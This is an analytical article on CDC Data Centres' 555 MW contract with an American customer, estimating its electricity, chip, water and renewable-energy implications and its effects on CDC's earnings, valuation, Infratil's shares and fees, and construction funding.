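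With Western Downs, these proposals total about 5.8 GW, more than three times the capacity now operating in Australia. The forecast of 3.9 GW by 2030 implies only about 2.3 GW of growth, and CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk will account for some of that. If the forecast is roughly right, most of the proposed capacity will not open this decade. CDC's contract is smaller than any of the five proposals, but a customer has agreed to pay for its capacity.

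### How it compares with Colossus 2

In September 2026, the world's largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI in Memphis. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated its IT power at 946 MW in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. CDC's contract is for a little under 60% of that capacity, spread over several campuses.

The largest American sites should be much bigger than 555 MW by the time CDC has delivered the full contract. Data Center World reports that Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 GW of an Ohio campus that OpenAI is expected to lease in full. That first part would be more than seven times the size of CDC's record Australian contract.

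## What 555 MW means in electricity, chips and water

If the customer used all 555 MW all year, its computers would need about 4.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, nearly as much as all the data centres on Australia's eastern grid combined used in the year to June 2026. The same power could run roughly 145,000 to 280,000 of Nvidia's recent AI chips. The sites should use very little water, although CDC's largest claim about its water savings does not accurately describe its present data centres.

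### Whether the 555 MW includes cooling

The 555 MW is ICT capacity, meaning power for the customer's computers alone. Infratil explained in July that CDC's older "built" figures were larger because they included "total infrastructure capacity, customer architectures, operational redundancy and power losses".

The sites will therefore draw more than 555 MW from the grid when the computers are running at full load. The usual measure of the extra is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no energy went to cooling, lighting or electrical losses.

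CDC's *2025 Sustainability. Secured* (2025) reports an average PUE of 1.38 in FY25, counting only sites that were at least half full. Emptier buildings usually have a higher PUE because much of the cooling and electrical equipment runs however few servers there are, so the average for CDC's whole portfolio was probably higher. The new buildings could still have a PUE below 1.38 if one customer fills them with modern equipment. CDC's March presentation gave a design PUE of 1.2.

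A site can run more computers on the same power supply if the customer lets its hardware run warmer. In an illustration for investors, CDC compared operation at 25°C, with a PUE of 1.3, and at 45°C, with a PUE of 1.1. A site with 130 MW of supply could run 100 MW of computers at 25°C and 119 MW at 45°C. Outside air can cool liquid at 45°C even on most hot days, so the site needs less refrigeration.

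| Assumption | PUE | Total power at full load | Electricity in a year at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers alone | 1.0 | 555 MW | 4.9 TWh |
| CDC's 45°C illustration | 1.1 | 611 MW | 5.3 TWh |
| CDC's design figure | 1.2 | 666 MW | 5.8 TWh |
| CDC's 25°C illustration | 1.3 | 722 MW | 6.3 TWh |
| CDC's reported average, FY25 | 1.38 | 766 MW | 6.7 TWh |

If the 555 MW had included cooling, the customer would have got only 402 MW for computers at the same price, assuming a PUE of 1.38.

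PUE is a yearly average, so these totals understate peak demand. Cooling uses the most electricity on the hottest afternoons, and CDC needs grid connections large enough to meet that peak.

### Electricity in a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 555 MW would use 555 × 8,760 = 4,861,800 megawatt-hours a year, or about 4.9 TWh. No data centre runs at full load all year, because customers keep some capacity in reserve and computers draw less power when they have less to do.

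Oxford Economics, a consultancy that forecasts data centre demand with Australia's energy market operator, expects future Australian data centres to draw about 2.8 GW on average from 3.8 GW of capacity once they mature, or roughly 75%. If the American customer's computers ran at 75% of 555 MW, they would use about 3.6 TWh a year. Adding cooling at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.38 brings the total to between 4.4 and 5.0 TWh. The simple figure of 4.9 TWh ignores both partial load and cooling, but these nearly cancel out, so it is a fair estimate of the sites' use. A customer training AI models around the clock could go well above 75%.

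Electricity use should be much lower in the first years. The average data centre used only about 27% of its grid connection in the year to June 2026, according to *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026) by AEMO, the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the power system in eastern and south-eastern Australia. At 27%, CDC's sites would use 1.6 to 1.8 TWh a year if their connections for this contract total 666 to 766 MW. AEMO expects a new site to take 5 to 10 years to reach its mature load. One customer moving into finished buildings may fill them faster than the many small tenants of an ordinary data centre, but much of the customer's 10-year minimum term could pass before the sites reach full use.

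#### Compared with New South Wales and Victoria

New South Wales draws about 65 TWh a year from the grid and Victoria a little over 40 TWh. At about 4.7 TWh a year, the middle of the realistic range, the whole contract would equal around 7% of New South Wales's grid use or 11% of Victoria's.

CDC will probably divide the load between New South Wales and Victoria. At the end of June it had 560 MW of leasable capacity under construction in New South Wales and 230 MW in Victoria. If the contract follows the same split, it would add about 3.3 TWh a year in New South Wales, or 5% of the state's use, and 1.4 TWh in Victoria, or 3%.

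Those additions would roughly double data centres' electricity use in each state. AEMO estimates that data centres on the eastern grid used about 5 TWh in the year to June 2026, with 66% of it (3.3 TWh) in New South Wales and 30% (1.5 TWh) in Victoria.

#### Compared with AEMO's forecast

AEMO expects data centres to use about 15 TWh in the year to June 2030 and 34 TWh in the year to June 2036, when they would account for 13% of consumption on the eastern grid. These figures come from Step Change, the scenario AEMO considers most likely. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026) puts the national totals only slightly higher, at 15.8 and 34.3 TWh, because few data centres are in Western Australia or the Northern Territory.

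The CDC contract would account for almost half of the growth to 2030 if the sites reached their mature load by then. It would account for about a sixth if they were using only 27% of their grid connection capacity. The true share is probably between the two, because the last buildings aren't due until March 2029. The forecast probably already includes this demand, because AEMO bases its figures partly on projects that developers and network companies report, and CDC's campuses are likely to be among them.

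AEMO's forecast changes a lot from one year to the next. Its 2025 forecast was 21.4 TWh for the year to June 2035, according to iTnews' *AEMO predicts seven-fold rise in data centre power use over next decade* (2026). The new forecast for the year to June 2036 is more than 50% higher.

AEMO also discounts most of what developers propose. It counts 225 projects totalling 67 GW, while its forecast of 34 TWh a year is an average draw of only 3.9 GW. It has reason to be sceptical, because developers cancelled 36% of the projects in its 2025 forecast. But the forecast leaves out some of the data centres proposed for Queensland (The New Daily, 2026), so demand could exceed it.

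### How many AI chips it could run

The number of chips that 555 MW can run depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of the power used by the equipment around it. An AI chip sits in a rack with ordinary processors, memory, power converters and network switches, and the racks connect to more switches and storage. Dividing 555,000 kW by the chip's power rating alone would therefore give far too high a number.

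Nvidia's Blackwell system, which was in wide use in 2026, normally has 72 AI chips in a rack. At 130 kW per rack, the lower end of CDC's range for Blackwell, each chip accounts for 1.8 kW. Assuming the network and storage outside the rack add another 10%, the total is about 2 kW per chip. The contract's full 555 MW could then power about 280,000 chips.

A real project suggests a lower number. The data centre company Verne agreed to supply the cloud company Nscale with 15 MW in Iceland for around 4,600 Blackwell Ultra chips, a later version, according to DCNN's *Data Centre Build News & Insights*. That is about 3.3 kW per chip, and at that rate 555 MW would power about 170,000 chips. The 15 MW may include power for cooling or spare capacity, either of which would make each chip's power use look higher than it is.

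The customer is unlikely to fill the buildings with Blackwell chips, because CDC will hand over the capacity between April 2027 and March 2029. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, needs about 250 to 580 kW per rack, according to CDC. The first Vera Rubin racks also have 72 chips, so at 250 kW per rack, with the same 10% allowance, each chip needs about 3.8 kW.

| Basis for the estimate | Power per chip | Chips in 555 MW |
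|---|---|---|
| Blackwell rack at 130 kW, plus 10% | 2.0 kW | about 280,000 |
| Verne and Nscale's Blackwell Ultra project | 3.3 kW | about 170,000 |
| Vera Rubin rack at 250 kW, plus 10% | 3.8 kW | about 145,000 |

The lower half of the range is more likely for this contract, but that would not mean less computing, because each new generation does more work per chip and per kilowatt. The number of racks falls even faster. By CDC's figures, 555 MW would power about 4,300 Blackwell racks at 130 kW each, or fewer than 1,000 Feynman racks at 580 kW each.

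All of this assumes that the customer buys from Nvidia and uses the space only for AI, but the customer's hardware is unknown. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips, which have different power needs. Any of them might also use part of the space for ordinary cloud servers, which would reduce the number of AI chips.

### Cooling with and without evaporation

Many large data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water. Air conditioners move heat from the computer room into a loop of chilled water. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, then moves the heat to a second loop of water, which carries it to a cooling tower. Some of the water evaporates there and takes the heat with it. The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes this process. The operator also drains some of the water so that minerals don't build up,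 and has to keep topping up the tower.

CDC's closed-loop system, which it calls LiquidCore, circulates the same water through sealed pipes. CDC fills it only once, at the end of construction. Systems that don't evaporate water usually remove heat from the building by blowing outside air across coils of pipe, with refrigeration when the air is too warm.

Fans and refrigeration use electricity, so an operator that saves water may use more power. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, warns that air-based or liquid cooling can cut water use but may raise PUE. CDC maintains that its system brings water use close to zero "without compromising PUE". Its average PUE of 1.38 neither proves nor disproves that, because CDC has no evaporative sites to compare it with. A higher PUE could add a lot to this contract's electricity use, about 0.5 TWh a year at full load for each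 extra 0.1. Letting the hardware run warmer reduces the need for refrigeration, so saving water would take much less extra power.

### Is 0.01 litres per kilowatt-hour plausible?

The industry measures water use with water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres a site consumes for cooling and humidification divided by the kilowatt-hours its computers use. CDC (2025) reports a WUE of 0.01. At that rate, the 555 MW would need about 49 million litres a year at full load, or about 20 Olympic pools.

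Amazon reports that its own data centres used 0.12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and puts the industry average at 0.84. At a full load of 555 MW, the computers would use about 580 million litres a year at Amazon's rate and 4.1 billion at the industry average. A high industry average makes Amazon's own result look better, so 0.84 is unlikely to be too low.

CDC's figure is plausible because a sealed loop loses almost no water. The water CDC does use is mainly for toilets, handwashing and humidifying the air, and most of it is rainwater. CDC says it follows the international standard for calculating WUE. As with PUE, the figure leaves out sites that are less than half full. WUE also excludes the water used to fill the pipes initially and any water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity. A closed-loop site that draws more power could therefore shift some of its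 water use to a coal plant elsewhere.

No one appears to have independently confirmed the 0.01 figure. KPMG's limited assurance on CDC's *Sustainability Report 2024* (2024) covered only greenhouse gas emissions.

### The 14 billion litres

The largest water claim linked to the deal is that CDC's cooling saves 14 billion litres a year. It comes from Quartr's summary of the 6 May investor call, and the summary gives no baseline. Infratil's notice and slides don't include the figure.

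CDC probably worked out this figure the same way as an earlier one. In *How Canberra drought made Aussie data centre developer into a liquid cooling pioneer*, CDC's chief strategy officer, Jack Dan, estimated a saving of 5 billion litres of water a year across 14 data centres with 302 MW of capacity, compared with normal data centres that rely on evaporative cooling. CDC's *Saving water on an epic scale* repeats the 5 billion litre figure and gives a saving of 706 million litres a year for the company's two Auckland centres, against a vaguer baseline of "similar sized data centres around the world".

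If all 302 MW ran all year, 5 billion litres of water would be 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is believable for a site that relies entirely on cooling towers. Evaporating a litre of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a tower has to evaporate about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, and it also uses the water it drains away. The 1.9 litres is also close to the 1.8 litres often quoted as typical for American data centres.

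The 5 billion litres was apparently the most water that CDC's buildings could save if customers used every megawatt and the alternative was a design that used a lot of water. CDC wrote that its systems "are designed to save up to" that amount. Later versions of the claim left out "designed" and "up to" and described the amount as water already saved.

The 14 billion litres is harder to defend as a saving CDC was already making. In March 2026 CDC was billing customers for 220 MW. Even if they had used all of it all year, CDC would have had to save 7.3 litres per kilowatt-hour to reach that figure, several times what a cooling tower uses. The saving would have been implausible even if CDC had run every data centre on the eastern grid, because together they used only about 5 TWh in the year to June.

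The claimed saving of 14 billion litres makes more sense as a projection. At the earlier rate of saving per megawatt, it would take about 850 MW, which is more than CDC had in operation but less than the 1,020 MW it had under contract. With all 1,020 MW in constant use, CDC would save about 7.4 billion litres a year if the comparison were Amazon's industry average instead of a fully evaporative site. That is roughly half the claim, and the American customer's share would be about 4 billion litres.

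The saving also depends on what the customer would have built otherwise. If the customer is Amazon, and it would otherwise have built a site that used water at Amazon's average rate, the saving on 555 MW would be only about 0.5 billion litres a year.

### What "100% renewable" rests on

CDC says that renewable electricity matched 100% of the power its data centres used in FY26, up from 95.8% in FY25. The data centres take their power from the public grid, which still gets some of its electricity from coal and gas. CDC bases its claim on contracts and certificates that cover the same amount of energy over a year.

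CDC described three arrangements in its FY25 update. In New Zealand it has an agreement with an electricity retailer. In Canberra it relies on the territory government's scheme, which supplies more than 95% renewable power. In the rest of Australia, where most of the American contract will probably be, CDC surrenders large-scale generation certificates to the federal regulator. A wind or solar farm earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and nobody else can use it once a buyer surrenders it. The customer pays for the certificates, and CDC adds no fee.

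CDC also counts customers' own renewable programmes towards its total. The American customer may well run one, since most hyperscalers already buy renewable power on a large scale. CDC's future claims would then depend heavily on that company's purchases. At its mature load, the contract would need 4.4 to 5.0 million certificates a year.

Critics of this accounting object that buying a certificate does not necessarily lead anyone to build new renewable generation. CDC's certificates come from "Australian certified renewable energy projects", which can include wind farms that opened years before the data centre. If a certificate comes from an old wind farm, the data centre adds to demand without adding to the supply of clean power, so a coal or gas plant may have to generate more. Defenders reply that each surrendered certificate leaves fewer for other buyers, which raises the price and makes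 new projects more profitable. That works when certificates are scarce but has little effect when they are plentiful.

The other objection is about timing. Data centres run all night, but CDC can match their annual use with certificates from solar farms that generate only by day. CDC usually surrenders certificates once a year, and it surrendered the last of those for FY25 in October 2025, more than six months after that year ended. The scheme allows this, but annual matching doesn't show which plants were running when the servers were using power.

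In February 2026 an alliance of industry groups, unions and environmental organisations asked the federal government to make data centre operators invest in new renewable energy, according to the Clean Energy Council's *Data centre rush must power itself says industry, unions and environment groups* (2026). The council represents renewable energy companies, which would gain from such a rule. The Climate Council (2026), which campaigns for action on climate change, also wants data centres to drive new renewable and storage capacity. It lists a slower shift to renewables as a risk if governments manage the growth of data centres badly.

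The federal government has taken up much of this criticism. Infratil told its shareholders that, under the plan the government set out in August, data centres would have to surrender certificates from new, additional generation and show that new firm capacity backs their load, meaning supply that is available when wind and sun are not. CDC's current method may not meet that standard. The existing certificate scheme ends in 2030, so even if the contract runs only for its 10-year minimum term, most of it will fall under whatever replaces the scheme.

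## What the contract adds to earnings and company value

Once the customer has taken up all 555 MW, the contract will probably add between A$0.9 billion and A$1.1 billion a year to CDC's EBITDAF. That is more than twice what the whole company earned in FY26. Because the contract price is secret, this estimate is based on CDC's forecasts for all its customers together.

### Two estimates of annual earnings

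Infratil expects 1.1 GW of CDC contracts to produce A$2.2 billion of EBITDAF a year when fully deployed, or about A$2 million per MW. The simplest estimate applies that average to the 555 MW contract, which gives about A$1.1 billion a year.

The American customer probably pays less than that average. It could have gone to another operator or built its own data centres, and a single contract saved CDC from having to find dozens of smaller tenants. Government agencies probably also pay extra for security, which raises the average. But CDC had reason not to discount too far, since few rivals could offer so much space by early 2029. When Infratil announced the deal, it said it still expected "mid-teens plus" percentage returns on its equity in CDC, which would be hard to achieve if the biggest tenant paid far below the going rate.

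A second estimate uses CDC's forecasts from before the deal, when other customers had contracted about 465 MW. In March, CDC forecast EBITDAF of A$680 million to A$720 million for FY27, nearly all of it from those customers. It expected to bill for 220 MW at the start of that year and 420 MW at the end, an average of 320 MW if billing rises evenly. The forecast's midpoint of A$700 million is then about A$2.2 million per MW. At that rate, all 465 MW would earn about A$1.0 billion in a full year. In May, CDC forecast about A$2 billion from all its contracts, including the 555 MW one, which leaves about A$1.0 billion for that contract.

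The answer depends on how early in FY27 the other customers start paying:

| Average capacity billed in FY27 | Other customers' earnings per MW | Full-year earnings from their 465 MW | Left for the American contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 MW (most start late) | A$2.4m | A$1.1bn | A$0.9bn |
| 320 MW (even growth) | A$2.2m | A$1.0bn | A$1.0bn |
| 350 MW (most start early) | A$2.0m | A$0.9bn | A$1.1bn |

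The lower end is more likely, given CDC's half-year results. CDC earned A$339 million from April to September, while deployed capacity rose from about 220 to 350 MW. That is about A$2.4 million per MW a year, as in the first row, although one-off service income may have inflated it. The May forecast of A$2 billion is also a round number, and an error of A$50 million in it would change the result by the same amount. A$1.0 billion is the best single guess, which would mean the American customer pays roughly a tenth less than the average.

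The customer's rent will be higher than these figures because running costs have already been deducted from them. CDC kept about 74% of its net revenue as EBITDAF in FY26, and its valuer assumes 83% in the long run. The rent is therefore probably between A$1.2 billion and A$1.5 billion a year, or A$12 billion to A$15 billion over the 10-year minimum term, excluding any electricity that CDC buys and charges on to the customer.

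### Why early profit is higher than early cash

CDC's forecasts include straight-lining. Where a lease has fixed annual increases, CDC adds up the rent for the whole term and reports an equal share each year, whatever the customer pays that year. CDC treats inflation-linked rent differently because the future increases are unknown.

Suppose a tenant pays A$100 million in the first year of a 10-year lease and 3% more each year after that. The total is A$1,146 million, so the landlord reports A$114.6 million every year:

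| Year | Cash rent (A$m) | Reported rent (A$m) | Reported minus cash (A$m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 114.6 | +14.6 |
| 3 | 106.1 | 114.6 | +8.5 |
| 6 | 115.9 | 114.6 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 130.5 | 114.6 | −15.8 |
| All 10 years | 1,146.4 | 1,146.4 | 0 |

By the end of the fifth year, the landlord has reported A$42 million more rent than it has received. If the tenant keeps paying, the landlord collects the difference in the second half of the lease.

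CDC has not said whether the American contract has fixed increases. If it has the same 3% increases, and the reported rent is A$1.35 billion, the customer would pay about A$170 million less than that in the first full year. The difference matters because CDC pays interest in cash and will have just finished the buildings that year.

The gap would be much wider if CDC spread the rent over all 30 years, with first-year cash about A$500 million below reported rent. Accounting rules allow a landlord to count renewal periods only if the tenant is reasonably certain to use them, so 10 years is the more likely basis. In a footnote, Infratil describes the period only as "over the term of the arrangement", which could mean 10 or 30 years.

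### What the renewal options are worth

A dollar of rent in 2050 is worth much less than a dollar in 2029, because an owner could invest the earlier dollar in the meantime. To compare them, investors discount each future payment by a fixed percentage a year. Level earnings of *E* a year for *n* years, at a discount rate of *r*, are worth

*E* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)] ÷ *r*

At an illustrative discount rate of 8%, the multiplier is 6.71 for 10 years and 11.26 for 30. Earnings of A$1.1 billion a year are worth about A$7.4 billion over the minimum term and A$12.4 billion over the maximum. The customer's 10-year commitment covers a third of the maximum term but about 60% of its value.

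| Assumption | First 10 years | All 30 years | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1.1bn every year, 8% discount rate | A$7.4bn | A$12.4bn | 60% |
| A$1.1bn every year, 12% discount rate | A$6.2bn | A$8.9bn | 70% |
| A$0.96bn in year 1, rising 3% a year, 8% discount rate | A$7.2bn | A$14.6bn | 50% |

The last row treats A$1.1 billion as a straight-lined average and shows the underlying cash. Rising rent makes the later years worth more, so a larger share of the value depends on renewal. If the contract earns A$1.0 billion a year instead of A$1.1 billion, all the values fall by about a tenth but the committed shares stay the same.

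These values are as of the day the space opens. In May 2026 they were about 15% lower, because the average megawatt was still about two years from opening. They also don't subtract the cost of construction, which at CDC's average rate per MW would slightly exceed the A$7.4 billion from the minimum term. On these assumptions, CDC would recover this cost in the first 10 years only if the rent were higher than estimated, and its profit would come from the period after that.

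If the customer leaves, CDC would keep some of the remaining A$5 billion because it would still own the buildings. If it let them again for 20% less, it would lose about A$1 billion in today's terms, using the first row. A year with the buildings empty would cost about another A$0.5 billion.

The options favour the customer more if they fix the rent in advance, because the customer then keeps the benefit when market rents rise and can leave when they fall. Options that reset the rent to the market level would be fairer to CDC, but Infratil has not said which kind this contract has.

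### Forecasts for FY27 to FY30

The American contract has not changed CDC's forecast for FY27, because none of its capacity opens before April 2027. CDC has raised that forecast several times for other reasons:

| Date | FY27 EBITDAF forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | About A$660m | Double the FY25 result |
| 26 March 2026 | A$680m–720m | New delivery outlook for existing contracts, plus continued demand |
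| 5 May 2026 | A$680m–720m | Unchanged by the American contract |
| 16 September 2026 | A$710m–750m | 70 MW of other contracts, cost savings and one-off service income |
| 18 November 2026 | A$730m–770m | Raised with the half-year results |

The November range comes from Quartr's *Infratil H1 2027 earnings summary*. To reach it, CDC has to earn A$391 million to A$431 million between October and March, 15% to 27% more than in the first half. That looks achievable because CDC started the second half with 350 MW deployed, well above its first-half average.

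The older forecasts were fairly safe when CDC made them. In September 2025, Infratil said customers had signed for about 95% of the lease revenue CDC needed to double its earnings by FY27. The main uncertainty was when buildings would open and customers would move in. Delays had already pushed the FY26 result to the bottom of its forecast range.

CDC expects earnings of more than A$1 billion in FY28. Withers describes this as a rise from nearly A$400 million "in the current year", but that figure was the result for FY26, which ended five weeks before the deal.

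Most of the FY28 figure should come from other customers. If CDC is billing them for 420 MW when the year begins, they would earn CDC about A$840 million at A$2 million per MW. The American customer is due to take an estimated 155 to 200 MW during the year. If that capacity opens evenly over the year, it would earn about half its full-year amount, or A$155 million to A$200 million. The total would be roughly A$1 billion, so a serious delay to the American customer's first buildings could cause CDC to miss its forecast.

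The contract would earn between A$0.7 billion and A$0.8 billion in FY29, on the same assumptions, and A$1.1 billion in FY30. On the May results call, Boyes said CDC was "on track to double again to $2 billion in FY '30". Infratil's figure of A$2.2 billion is the annual rate of earnings that CDC would reach by the end of FY29, not a forecast of its earnings for that year.

#### The later 70 MW

Part of the A$2.2 billion comes from 70 MW of contracts unrelated to the American customer. CDC confirmed them in September and is due to deliver the capacity in late FY27 and early FY28, before most of the 555 MW. The 70 MW probably includes 14 MW in New Zealand that CDC had signed by the end of June.

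At the average rate, 70 MW would earn about A$140 million a year. Infratil's forecast for all contracts rose by A$200 million, from "approximately $2 billion" in May to A$2.2 billion in September. The smaller contracts may earn more per MW than average, but rounding in the two totals could alone explain the difference.

Some of the 70 MW arrives before FY27 ends, so it raised that year's forecast. The American deal therefore did not raise the FY27 guidance, and it does not account for all of the increase to A$2.2 billion.

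### The jump in Infratil's shares

Infratil's shares rose 12% in Wellington on 6 May, their biggest gain in more than five years, according to Withers. On the Australian exchange they were up 12.1% at A$11.77 early that afternoon, Hanson reported in *Infratil shares rally after CDC secures 555 megawatts deal with US customer*.

At that price, each share had gained about A$1.27. Infratil has about a billion shares, so its market value had risen by about A$1.3 billion. It owns just under half of CDC, which suggests that investors thought the deal added about A$2.6 billion to CDC's total value. The figure could be higher if some of them had already expected a large contract. In March, CDC had told investors that it was having "even more conversations" with big customers about their needs.

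The gain of A$2.6 billion is much less than the A$7.4 billion of committed earnings because shareholders also bear the cost of construction. Investors had presumably also assumed that CDC would eventually find a tenant for these campuses, so the gain reflects only how much more a signed lease was worth than that expectation.

In its results statement on NZX, the New Zealand stock exchange, Infratil credited the announcement with "adding approximately 35% of returns since 31 March". The rise on the day of the announcement was 12%, so the phrase, though ambiguous, shouldn't be read as a 35% jump on the news.

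### CDC's valuation before and after the deal

Infratil publishes an independent valuation of CDC every quarter. The figures below are for all of CDC's equity, which is the value of the business minus its debts.

| Date | Midpoint | Range | Infratil's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | A$13.6bn | – | A$6.7bn |
| 30 September 2025 | A$13.6bn | A$12.8bn–14.5bn | A$6.8bn |
| 31 December 2025 | A$14.0bn | A$13.1bn–15.0bn | A$7.0bn |
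| 31 March 2026 | A$15.0bn | A$14.1bn–16.0bn | A$7.5bn |
| 30 June 2026 | A$18.5bn | A$17.5bn–19.7bn | A$9.2bn |
| 30 September 2026 | A$18.45bn | A$17.4bn–19.6bn | A$9.2bn |

About half the increase in the March quarter came from the A$500 million that shareholders put into CDC in February. The March valuation did not include the American contract.

The valuer forecasts the cash CDC will have left for shareholders each year until 2055, after running costs, construction and payments to lenders. It then discounts that cash at the cost of equity, the yearly return investors would want for taking the risk. The forecast includes sites that CDC plans to develop by 2040, even where no customer has signed.

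Infratil gave three reasons for the A$3.5 billion rise in the June quarter: CDC had signed the American contract and the 14 MW in New Zealand, it had sped up construction to supply them, and the valuer had added 1.3 GW of future capacity. Infratil did not say how much each contributed. In its August newsletter, it wrote that "much of this increase" came from the valuation now including the 555 MW contract, which investors had already factored into the share price.

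The published pipeline grew from about 2 GW to 3.9 GW. The valuer's forecast grew by less because it already included 550 MW of that increase. Infratil had not shown this capacity before because its earlier lists stopped at FY34.

The valuation would have risen further if the cost of equity had stayed the same. The valuer raised it from 11.84% to 12.45%, partly because interest rates had risen and partly because CDC was borrowing more to build. The change cuts the value of a dollar due in 10 years by about 5%, and a dollar due in 20 years by about 10%. The American contract made CDC's income safer, which should have lowered the rate, but the extra 1.3 GW of unsold capacity cancelled this out.

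The September valuation was A$78 million lower than June's, a fall of less than half a percent. Infratil said that progress with customers and sites had added value, but markets were by then expecting higher interest rates for years ahead, which raised the forecast interest bill on CDC's large debt. Infratil had also reported a fall, of 1%, in the June quarter of 2025, mainly because of higher expected rates.

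A comparison with other data centre companies suggests that A$18.5 billion is not extravagant. Boyes told analysts in May that listed peers were worth a multiple of contracted earnings in the "mid- to high teens", after adjusting for construction still to be paid for. CDC's equity and net debt totalled A$24.5 billion at the end of June. Finishing the buildings its customers have signed for might add A$7 billion, bringing the total to A$31.5 billion, or about 14 times its A$2.2 billion of contracted earnings. But peers' share prices depend on the same demand for AI computing, so they would fall with CDC's value if that demand weakened.

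Investors in Infratil are more cautious than its valuers. Infratil's net assets were worth NZ$17.94 a share in September, according to Quartr's summary, but the shares traded at NZ$13.70 on 18 November, about 24% less. Infratil owns many other businesses and pays fees to an outside manager, so doubts about CDC may explain only part of the discount. Infratil says contracts support "over half" of the valuations of CDC and Infratil's American renewable energy business, so a large part of those valuations depends on customers who have not signed.

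### Why a rise in value produced a loss

Infratil reported a net loss of NZ$248 million for the six months to September 2026, after a profit of NZ$606 million a year earlier. It set aside NZ$256 million for performance fees in the same half. Without that provision it would have roughly broken even, ignoring tax.

The fees go to Morrison, the investment firm that manages Infratil and earns more when Infratil's assets gain value. CDC's higher valuation led to the provision, according to News Wire's *Infratil lifts earnings guidance as CDC data centre earnings jump* (2026), an AI-written article that cites the broadcaster RNZ. Quartr's summary of the half-year documents gives the same amount.

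The rise in CDC's valuation added about A$1.7 billion (NZ$2.1 billion) to the value of Infratil's stake in the half-year, but most of that gain did not count towards Infratil's profit. Infratil owns less than half of CDC, so its accounts include its share of CDC's profit rather than the change in CDC's value. The provision for the fee, equal to about 12% of the gain, was deducted from profit immediately.

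The provision accounts for only 30% of the NZ$854 million swing from profit to loss, though News Wire reports that it was the main reason. One-off gains may also have contributed by raising the earlier profit, since Infratil sold several businesses during FY26.

A strong rise in CDC's valuation also contributed to Infratil's net fee accrual of NZ$93.6 million in the same half of 2024, according to the NZ Herald. The new provision is almost three times as large.

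The NZ$256 million fee could still change. The final amount depends on valuations at 31 March 2027, and Infratil pays performance fees over three years, subject to adjustment, according to Quartr's *Infratil (IFT) AGM 2025 summary*. A lower valuation of CDC on that date would reduce the fee. If the valuation holds, Infratil's shareholders will owe Morrison a fee on the increase before the American customer has paid any rent.

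## How the construction is paid for

CDC is borrowing most of the money for the new buildings. At its current average cost per megawatt, 555 MW of capacity would cost about A$8.3 billion, excluding land. The contract's estimated earnings of A$1.0 billion a year would be a return of about 12% on that cost. CDC can probably build this capacity without asking its shareholders for more money, but it has expanded its plans since May and might need new equity for the rest.

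### Spending and funding before the deal

CDC expects to spend A$3.8 billion to A$4.2 billion on construction in FY27, excluding land. That is about twice the A$2.1 billion it spent in FY26, within its forecast range of A$1.9 billion to A$2.2 billion. Infratil gives the FY27 date for this forecast, although Withers places it in "2027-28". CDC is therefore spending this money before the American customer's first capacity opens.

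CDC's forecast earnings of about A$750 million for the year cover only a small part of that spending, and it also has to pay interest from them. At the end of March 2026, it had A$3.9 billion in cash and committed bank loans that it had not yet used.

Two earlier steps had helped build that reserve. In February CDC's main shareholders put in A$500 million of equity, half of it from Infratil. The American contract did not prompt this investment. Infratil had discussed the equity raising with investors in November 2025, and its *CDC Independent Valuation Update* (2026), published in January, reported that it still expected to invest its A$250 million by the end of March.

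CDC also separated its New Zealand business from its Australian one, which brought the Australian business A$827 million and reduced its debt. Infratil hasn't said where the New Zealand business got the money. It probably borrowed at least part of it, since Infratil says the New Zealand business can use its own debt capacity. If so, the separation moved debt from one part of CDC to another and gave the group as a whole little new money. Neither the A$827 million nor the A$500 million should be added to the A$3.9 billion, because both had already gone towards cash or lower debt by then.

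CDC's net debt rose from A$3.6 billion in March 2025 to A$5.0 billion a year later, according to its valuer. It then rose by almost A$1 billion in three months, to A$6.0 billion in June 2026. At that pace, debt would grow by about as much in a year as CDC plans to spend on construction.

### How a signed contract supports borrowing

Once a tenant has signed, a bank lending against a data centre can compare the rent with the interest instead of trusting the owner to find tenants. If CDC borrowed the full A$8.3 billion at 6.5%, roughly what it now pays on 10-year bonds, the interest would be about A$540 million a year. The contract's estimated earnings are almost twice that.

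The tenant's credit also matters, because its rent repays the loan. The American customer probably has a higher credit rating than CDC, so lenders may accept a lower interest rate than they would with a less creditworthy tenant.

In a *Case Study* on data centres, Moody's describes how it rated WULF Compute, part of the American company TeraWulf. Google had agreed to support the leases of WULF Compute's largest tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, and Moody's saw the long leases as stabilising. It also considered the risks of construction and of relying on a few tenants. To protect its lenders, WULF Compute has to repay part of the debt on a schedule, keep a cash reserve for debt payments and limit further borrowing. Rent from tenants goes into a controlled account, from which the company's bills are paid in a fixed order.

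Infratil has not said whether CDC's lenders have similar protections. CDC's recent bonds depend on its Australian business as a whole, so rent from existing tenants can pay the interest while the new buildings are under construction.

### Moody's rating and what could lower it

Moody's gave CDC's Australian business its Baa2 rating on 21 April 2026, two weeks before CDC announced the contract. The outlook is stable, which means Moody's did not expect to change the rating soon. Moody's Ratings' webinar invitation, *CDC Data Centres Australia* (2026), calls the rating "secured", meaning it applies to debt with a claim on CDC's assets if the company fails to pay.

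Infratil lists four strengths that Moody's recognised:

- Demand is strong and CDC's earnings growth is predictable.
- More than 90% of revenue comes from investment-grade customers.
- Leases last 28.4 years on average, including renewal options.
- CDC builds in stages as demand appears, which reduces the risk of delays and empty buildings.

The American contract supports the first two points but is less helpful on the third, because the customer has committed to only 10 years. The fourth has become less convincing since April. At the end of September, CDC had about 260 MW more capacity operating or under construction than customers had signed for.

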